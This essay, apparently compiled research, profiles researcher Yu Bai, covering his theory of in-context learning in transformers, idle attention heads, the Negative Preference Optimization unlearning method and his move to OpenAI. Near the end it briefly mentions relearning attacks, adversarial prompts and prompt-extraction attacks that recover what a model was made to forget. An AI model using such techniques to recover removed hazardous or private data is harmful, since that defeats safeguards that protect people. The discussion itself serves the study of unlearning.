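Bai and colleagues proved results about training. For linear regression with n training sequences, the trained network's expected loss exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most about √(κ²d²/n) + dσ²/N. But the theorem assumes without proving that training finds the network with the lowest empirical risk. That risk is a non-convex function of the network's weights, and Bai's thesis was about when gradient methods can minimize such functions. Even a network that reaches the minimum only has to predict as well as the constructed one, and may compute its predictions differently.

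The experiments mostly support the assumption. Bai and colleagues trained a network with the ReLU architecture from the theory on each of five basic tasks, and on four of them it roughly matched the best standard method. It fell short on sparse regression, where only 3 of 20 weights were non-zero and the network was given ten examples. The proof shows that a transformer can carry out Lasso here, but a network trained in the ordinary way did not even beat least squares. Bai and colleagues had to add a second training loss that rewarded the network for representing the true weights internally, and to train for two million steps instead of 300,000. The network then did better than least squares but matched Lasso only for some penalties.

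Lin and colleagues also found in early experiments that their trained networks did poorly when the distribution of rewards changed or the game ran for more rounds than in training. LinUCB would keep working in a longer game, so the networks had probably not learned it as a general procedure. Lin and colleagues left open which algorithm the networks run. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their network generalized to tasks outside its training distribution.

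In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of trained transformers. Their labels follow y = w·Φ(x) plus noise, where Φ is a fixed neural network and w changes from one sequence to the next. They proved that a transformer can compute Φ(x) and then do ridge regression on the result, which is the natural method for this problem. Trained transformers with 12 layers also came close to the best possible error.

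Guo and colleagues used linear probes, regressions that estimate a given quantity from a layer's output, to find out what each layer contained. In one network, Φ(x) appeared at layer 5, and layer 6 copied it to the token holding the label. From layer 7 on, the output moved steadily towards the ridge prediction. These steps follow the same order as in the construction, although they were not as clearly separated in every network.

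A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also ran a more direct test. They cut a trained network after layer 4 and gave the upper part ordinary linear problems through a newly trained input layer. The upper part solved them almost optimally. The input layer could not have solved the problems alone, because a one-layer transformer trained on its own did no better than a trivial guess.

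This is good evidence that the upper layers had learned a reusable method for linear regression, but it doesn't show that the method is gradient descent. All the data were synthetic, and when Guo and colleagues mixed several possible functions Φ, they found signs of post-ICL validation only in some settings.

### Idle heads in language models

The last of these papers, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024), is based on Bai's work at Salesforce and includes evidence from real language models. In many attention heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, even if that token only marks the start. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The paper explains it as a way for a head to do nothing. Softmax forces the attention weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its attention somewhere. Attending to the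 first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vector, the Vhⱼ in the attention formula, is close to zero.

Guo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of characters. Normally each character depends only on the one before it, with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. The attention head learned to do this copying and attended to the first token at all other times. When they switched the head off, the model's copying became worse than random guessing, but its ordinary predictions did not suffer.

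A feedback loop explains why the effect becomes so extreme. If the first token's value vector is small, attending to it does little harm to the predictions, so training moves more attention there. What remains of the value vector then disturbs the predictions more, so training shrinks it further. In a simplified model, the attention score grows like half the logarithm of training time. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, and it did when Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU in the small model.

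In Llama 2, a language model from Meta, Guo and colleagues found an attention head that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. This behavior is simpler than comparing regression methods, but it does show a language model using different parts for different data. They also followed the training of another language model, OLMo. As the theory predicts, the first token's value vector shrank and its attention scores became nearly identical across the other tokens, but the evidence for logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

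## What has Bai done on machine unlearning and at OpenAI, and which views are on record?

The part of Bai's work closest to AI safety is a method for machine unlearning, which changes a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts. Language models memorize some of their training text, which can include private data, copyrighted books and material that might help someone make a biological weapon. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also let people demand that their data be deleted. A developer could retrain the model without the unwanted texts, but this is usually too expensive.

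While at Salesforce, Bai worked on this problem with Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and Song Mei of the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided computing power. Their paper, *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), proposes a small change to gradient ascent, the most common unlearning method.

### How gradient ascent wrecks a model

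A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Training uses gradient descent to reduce the loss −log π(y|x) on the training examples, which makes the answers in those examples more likely. Gradient ascent instead increases this loss on the examples to forget, called the forget set, which makes their answers less likely.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the model gives the training answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a score that depends on the weights. The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. In ordinary training, p approaches 1, so the slope shrinks to zero and learning slows down. In gradient ascent, p approaches 0 and the slope approaches 1, so each step keeps lowering z by about the same amount, long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Because a network uses the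 same weights for many tasks, these continued changes damage abilities that nobody wanted to remove.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, a language model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. The forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, since a model that had never seen the forget set would still write proper sentences.

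### A push that fades

The new loss comes from direct preference optimization, a way of training models on human judgements. That method takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and, relative to the original model, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Zhang and colleagues treat each example in the forget set as a rejected answer without a preferred partner. Dropping the term for the preferred answer leaves negative preference optimization, or NPO, which minimizes

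L = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

Here π₀ is the original model, so r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The developer chooses the positive number β.

The derivative of log(1 + r^β) with respect to log r is βr^β/(1 + r^β). Multiplying by 2/β cancels the β in front, and the gradient of log r equals that of log π because π₀ never changes. Therefore

∇L = the average of [2r^β/(1 + r^β)] ∇log π(y|x).

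Gradient ascent has the same formula without the factor in square brackets. At the start, r = 1 and the factor is 1, so both methods take the same first step. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.54 when log r reaches −10 and to about 0.013 at −50, so NPO's updates shrink once the model has forgotten the text. A 50-token answer reaches −50 if each token becomes only 2.7 times less likely. A smaller β delays the shrinking. With β = 0.01, the factor at −50 is still 0.76, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

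In the yes-or-no example, if z starts at 0 and the step size is 1, gradient ascent lowers z by about 99 in 100 steps and 999 in 1,000. NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by about 30 in 100 steps and 53 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues proved the general pattern for logistic regression, where the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent. Under NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model drifts far more slowly but still without limit.

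The proof requires at least as many features as examples to forget, and those examples must be nearly at right angles to one another. The proof does not cover language models. An experiment on a small classifier, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, showed the predicted difference. Gradient ascent matched a retrained model on the examples to forget, but its predictions on the other examples kept getting worse. Adding a retain loss, the ordinary training loss on the examples to keep, did not prevent this. With NPO and a retain loss, the damage grew slowly and then levelled off.

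### Forgetting invented authors

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from these pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. For comparison, they trained another copy only on the remaining authors.

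They measured model utility, which covers general abilities and real-world knowledge, and forget quality. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a difference between the unlearned model's scores on the forgotten questions and the retrained copy's scores. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

| Share of authors to forget | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
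|---|---|
| 1% | NPO and some older methods |
| 5% | only versions of NPO |
| 10% | NPO with a retain loss, but no older method |
| 20% and 30% | only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50% and 90% | NPO with a retain loss, after tuning |

NPO with a standard retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001 when forgetting 50% of the data. Weighting the retain loss five times as heavily, or twelve times when forgetting 90%, raised forget quality above 0.05 and kept model utility above 0.55.

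The forget-quality threshold is lenient, because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves only 40 questions, so the two cumulative distributions of scores can differ by as much as 0.30 at some point and still pass. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.11. The results for 10% and above are therefore more convincing than those for 1%.

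Tuning is also a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues could choose the weight of the retain loss by comparing the result with a retrained model, but a developer who had such a model would not need unlearning. Choosing when to stop is difficult for the same reason, though NPO has an advantage here. In the test of forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent performed best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply, whereas NPO levelled off and stayed stable.

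Surprisingly, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 in the 10% test improved forgetting as well as the model's utility, although forget quality fell again between 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model did give fluent but wrong answers. A retrained model would do the same, so this counts as success on TOFU. But if a real person had asked for deletion, the model would now be making up false statements about them.

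### Does the forgetting last?

These tests record a model's answers right after unlearning, so they do not show that the information has left the weights. NPO's loss depends only on the probability of particular answers to particular prompts, so rewording a question or training the model further might bring a fact back. The fading push could even make this easier, because it protects the model by keeping it close to the original. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future work study adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's training.

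Bai's co-authors on NPO all worked on a follow-up, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), but Bai did not. The paper traces a weakness of NPO, which it calls reference model bias, to the comparison with the original model. It describes two consequences of this bias, both of which follow from the factor 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

One consequence is that NPO distributes unlearning poorly across texts. Suppose the original model gave one answer a probability of e⁻¹ and another e⁻³⁰, and unlearning has since divided both by e²⁰. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.24 for both, although the original model had hardly memorized the second answer. The other consequence is that the factor does not yet slow unlearning in the first steps, because r, and therefore the factor, is still close to 1 for every text.

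Fan and colleagues propose an alternative, SimNPO, that drops the comparison with the original model. They report that it does better than existing methods on TOFU and on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, and that it is robust against relearning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to recover what it has forgotten.

An attacker might also want to know what the developer tried to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) is about recovering the forgotten prompts, and it describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent. NPO is easy to apply because it needs no replacement answer, but it therefore does not specify what the model will say instead.

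Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training text for these two models. Because outsiders can download the models and train them further, OpenAI also trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry and in hacking. It concluded that the model stayed below its threshold for high risk in both areas.

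### The move to OpenAI

Bai probably moved to OpenAI in 2024. The seminar announcement for January of that year still listed Salesforce as Bai's employer. So did the October 2024 version of the NPO paper, but researchers often keep the affiliation under which they did the work. In a version of the paper on idle attention heads dated 8 November 2024, Guo and colleagues noted that Bai's work on it was "done at Salesforce AI Research" and gave a private email address for Bai, which suggests that Bai had left by then.

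OpenAI names a Yu Bai in its credits for o1, a model it trained to reason at length before answering. This is very likely the same person, since John Duchi's page confirms that Bai works at OpenAI. The company released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December.

The o1 credits are the most specific of the lists that include Bai. They divide the people in reasoning research into foundational contributors, leaders, core contributors and contributors, and Bai is one of about 90 people in the last group. Separate lists cover safety research, safety infrastructure and tests for dangerous capabilities. Several people appear under both reasoning and safety, but Bai appears only under reasoning. That fits Bai's background in reinforcement learning and transformers, though the list does not describe individual contributions.

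The gpt-oss model card lists its 124 contributors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alphabetically and without roles.

One design choice in these models is close to Bai's earlier research on idle attention heads. In gpt-oss, each head has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets its attention weights sum to less than one, so an idle head need not attend to anything. With two tokens that both have a score of 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. If the extra term is e⁴, or about 55, each weight falls to about 0.02 and the head contributes very little. This resemblance does not justify crediting Bai with the feature. OpenAI cites two 2023 works by other researchers for it and does not say in the card who built it.

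OpenAI (2025) lists several hundred contributors in its April announcement of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but neither Bai nor Mei is among them. The omission proves little. It does not mean that Bai was away from the company, since the o1 credits are older and the gpt-oss card followed four months later. Such lists show that a company counted someone as part of a project, but not how much that person did.

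In June 2026, the website Digg reproduced a biography from Bai's X account that read "Training Accelerations @OpenAI". The phrase suggests that he works on making model training faster, but it could cover anything from new algorithms to software for chips.

### Outside papers and public views

Bai's name has continued to appear on papers from outside OpenAI, and CSAuthors lists two from 2025. *Text2Data*, a February conference paper, is about generating data from text descriptions when examples are scarce, and may well date from the Salesforce years. *LLM Economist*, from July, is closer to Bai's research on games. Judging by its subtitle, it concerns mechanism design, which means designing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. The players in this case are a large simulated population.

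No known essay, talk or signed letter states Bai's position on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. Bai's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists machine learning theory as the only interest. The nearest thing to a statement is the introduction to the NPO paper, which Bai wrote with three co-authors. It gives privacy, copyright and biological weapons as reasons to work on unlearning. Lin, one of the co-authors, is more explicit about the purpose of such research and mentions building "mathematically motivated algorithms for AI alignment" in *About me*.

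Working at OpenAI does not mean that Bai shares the company's positions. The name "Yu Bai" on an open letter would not establish Bai's views either, unless it was listed with an affiliation, because many researchers have that name.
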